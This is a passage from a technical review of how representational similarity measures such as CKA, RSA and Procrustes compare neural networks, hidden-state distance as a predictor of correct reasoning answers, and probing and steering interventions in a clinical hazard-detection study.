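| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, signed so that higher is better. The other three show how well the score separates same-group pairs of models from mixed pairs. For these, a perfect result is 1, and the chance level is the share of pairs from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five models.

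PWCCA ranked first at ordering BERT's layers, but its relationship to the models' predictions had the wrong sign in both tests. CKA was essentially unrelated to differences in accuracy but moderately related to differences in output. This is possible because two models can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different sentences.

The accuracy correlations are also very uncertain. Ten models make 45 pairs, but because the pairs share models, the standard error could be as large as 0.32, compared with 0.15 if the pairs were independent. Even the best measure's correlation of 0.35 may be due to chance.

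Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Klabunde and colleagues cautiously recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models. But for a study of one behaviour, the result on the test for that behaviour is a better guide than the overall ranking.

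A small change in preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether they first rescale each layer's hidden states to the same total size. On the random-labels test for BERT, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86. Training on random labels apparently changed the overall size of the hidden states, and rescaling removes that difference.

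### How far measures agree

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites correlations from a 2024 preprint by Soni and colleagues between three measures that neuroscientists use to score how closely networks resemble brains. The measures are RSA, CKA and ridge regression, which predicts each brain response from a weighted sum of a network's neurons. Across a collection of networks, the correlation was 0.73 between RSA and ridge regression scores, 0.67 between CKA and ridge regression, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA.

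Measures with these correlations still rank many pairs of networks in opposite orders. If two sets of scores are roughly normal with correlation r, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. RSA and CKA would therefore give different answers about which of two networks is more like the brain for 28% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated measures.

*Mind over metrics*, in The Transmitter, describes some versions of RSA and CKA as essentially identical, so much of their disagreement may come from details such as centring.

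*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares trained recurrent networks with electrode recordings from the brains of nonhuman primates. The similarity measures differed on which networks were closest to the recordings. They also differed on whether the networks were closer to the recordings than a baseline made of modified copies of those recordings.

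Yamins and Nayebi attribute part of the disagreement to differences that don't matter for the task, such as duplicated neurons. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and another has one copy of the first neuron and ten of the other. The CKA between the two layers is 0.77, even though ridge regression could predict each layer almost perfectly from the other. The next layer could also cancel the duplication by dividing the copies' weights by ten.

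They predict from this that ridge regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA among networks that perform well. They report that *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) instead found that RSA and CKA were more closely related to behaviour. They attribute this to the many networks in that comparison that had random weights and performed poorly, but nobody has yet tested whether the result reverses without them.

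Similarity to the brain is a poor guide to similarity in behaviour. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, an analysis of vision models, found that correlations between neural and behavioural scores were quite low and sometimes negative.

### Matching scores, different neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, built networks with matching scores but different internal organisation. They trained 20 small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an added term in the training objective that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5% with the added term. They then compared both groups with the ordinary networks.

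| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The measure in the fourth row treats each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the images, then compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. Its scores differed sharply between the groups, while RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores showed no significant difference. The reported standard errors make a CKA difference of more than about 0.003 unlikely, which is good evidence that the groups' CKA scores are nearly equal. Their Procrustes scores could still differ by 0.02.

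The CKA result follows partly from how CKA is defined. CKA ignores rotations, and a rotation can turn neurons that each respond to one digit into neurons that respond to several. The experiment adds evidence that such differences can affect behaviour, although the effect on blurred digits was modest (p < 0.05).

The scores were also close to their maximum for every pair. A network that separates ten digits well will place images of the same digit together, whatever role each neuron plays. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* likewise argues that two systems can easily obtain a high RSA score in object recognition, so the score is weak evidence that a network recognises objects as people do.

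Yamins and Nayebi argue that such mismatches should disappear on harder tasks. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without redundant neurons, and linear maps relate their hidden states in two adjacent layers, then their individual neurons must also match. Digit recognition is an easy task with many solutions, so the experiment by Bertram and colleagues does not contradict the proof. But the proof does not support most comparisons of language models, because researchers usually compare the running hidden state that connects the attention and feed-forward parts of each transformer layer. The conclusion about matching neurons holds inside those parts but not for the running hidden state.

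### The size and direction of hidden-state changes

Cosine similarity ignores the length of hidden states, which may carry information about behaviour. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far a language model's hidden state moves from one token to the next as it works through a problem. Their score averages these distances over the response, with more weight on the layers that change the hidden state most. In reasoning models, hidden states tended to move further when the answer was correct than when it was incorrect.

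They also replaced distance with cosine similarity, which predicted correct answers much less well, and concluded that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement. But the comparison should have reversed the sign of cosine, because cosine falls as the hidden state moves further. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cosine had an AUC of 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. This means that the correct answer had the lower cosine 84% of the time, so cosine is a good predictor once the sign is reversed.

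The table averages the AUC over three Qwen3 models, with the sign reversed for cosine and for response length.

| Dataset | Weighted distance | Plain distance | Cosine | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
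| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Plain distance is the fair comparison for cosine, because neither uses layer weights. It did better by about 0.04 on four of the datasets and slightly worse on GSM8K. Distance also depends on direction, since

$$\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert^2=\lVert h_t\rVert^2+\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert^2-2\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert\cos(h_t,h_{t-1})$$

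where h_t is the hidden state at token t. The results therefore suggest that the lengths add a little information to the angle. They don't show that size matters and direction doesn't.

Response length predicted correct answers about as well as the weighted distance, because these models' correct responses tend to be shorter. Furuya and Tanimura checked one model on MATH-500 and found that the weighted distance still helped predict correct answers among responses of similar length.

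The relation between the score and correctness varies between models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not a reasoning model, hidden states moved less for correct answers on MATH-500 than for incorrect ones. A researcher would need some answers of known correctness to find out whether a higher score goes with correct or incorrect answers in a given model.

The relation between score and accuracy can also reverse when the model changes. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, its accuracy on the same problems rose slightly while the weighted distance fell steadily. On GPQA-Diamond, letting the model think before answering raised its accuracy substantially but lowered the score. A score that predicts which of a model's answers are correct may therefore be useless for judging which version of the model is better.

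### A signal that researchers could not use

A hidden state can contain information that a model does not use in its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* tested this with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent attention. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. In its written responses, the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

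The study describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but that figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUC, which are different quantities. The detection rate also depends on how the researchers searched the responses for keywords, and a refined search raised it to 73%.

The classifier may also have relied on writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Guessing "hazard" for every physician-written case would give an AUC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The classifier already reached an AUC of 0.954 in layer 3, which fits the idea that simple text features were enough. Testing it on physician-written cases alone would show how much of its performance depends on the hazard itself.

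### What interventions add

Classifiers and similarity scores provide only correlational evidence. An intervention, which changes a hidden state while the model runs, can show that a direction affects behaviour if the output also changes. The clinical study tested several interventions and counted how many previously missed hazards the model flagged and how many correct detections it lost.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
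|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying 20 hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a "detection" direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a random direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Adding the "detection" direction, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

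Steerling-8B is a model built to pass its computations through named medical concepts. The "detection" direction is the mean hidden state for hazards that Qwen flagged minus the mean for hazards it missed.

Suppressing hazard concepts corrected 17 cases, but suppressing random concepts did at least as well. Without that random control, the 17 corrections would look like evidence that the hazard concepts matter. At strength 10, the detection direction produced a net gain of 15 cases, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the matching control. At strength 5, the detection direction had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the detection direction probably does have a specific effect. But these counts cover only hazards, so an intervention that made the model report hazards more often, whether or not one was present, would also look like a correction.

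A failed intervention is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into simpler components, yielded 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 did not change the model's output. One explanation, proposed in the study, is that later layers compensated for the edit. The features may equally have reflected writing style, or the edit may have been too weak to affect the output. Measuring how much the edit changed later hidden states and next-word probabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

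A successful intervention shows that pushing the hidden state in some direction can change the model's answer, but it does not show that the model normally uses that direction. A strong push can also produce hidden states that never occur in ordinary use.

Interventions can test a similarity score directly. If two pushes have the same length and are both perpendicular to the original hidden state, the edited states have exactly the same cosine with the original, even if the pushes affect the output differently. The comparison at strength 5 is close to this design, and it found 10 cases gained in one direction and 6 lost in the other. Repeating it with many random directions and several strengths would show how much a given fall in cosine typically changes a model's answers, and how much this effect varies with direction.
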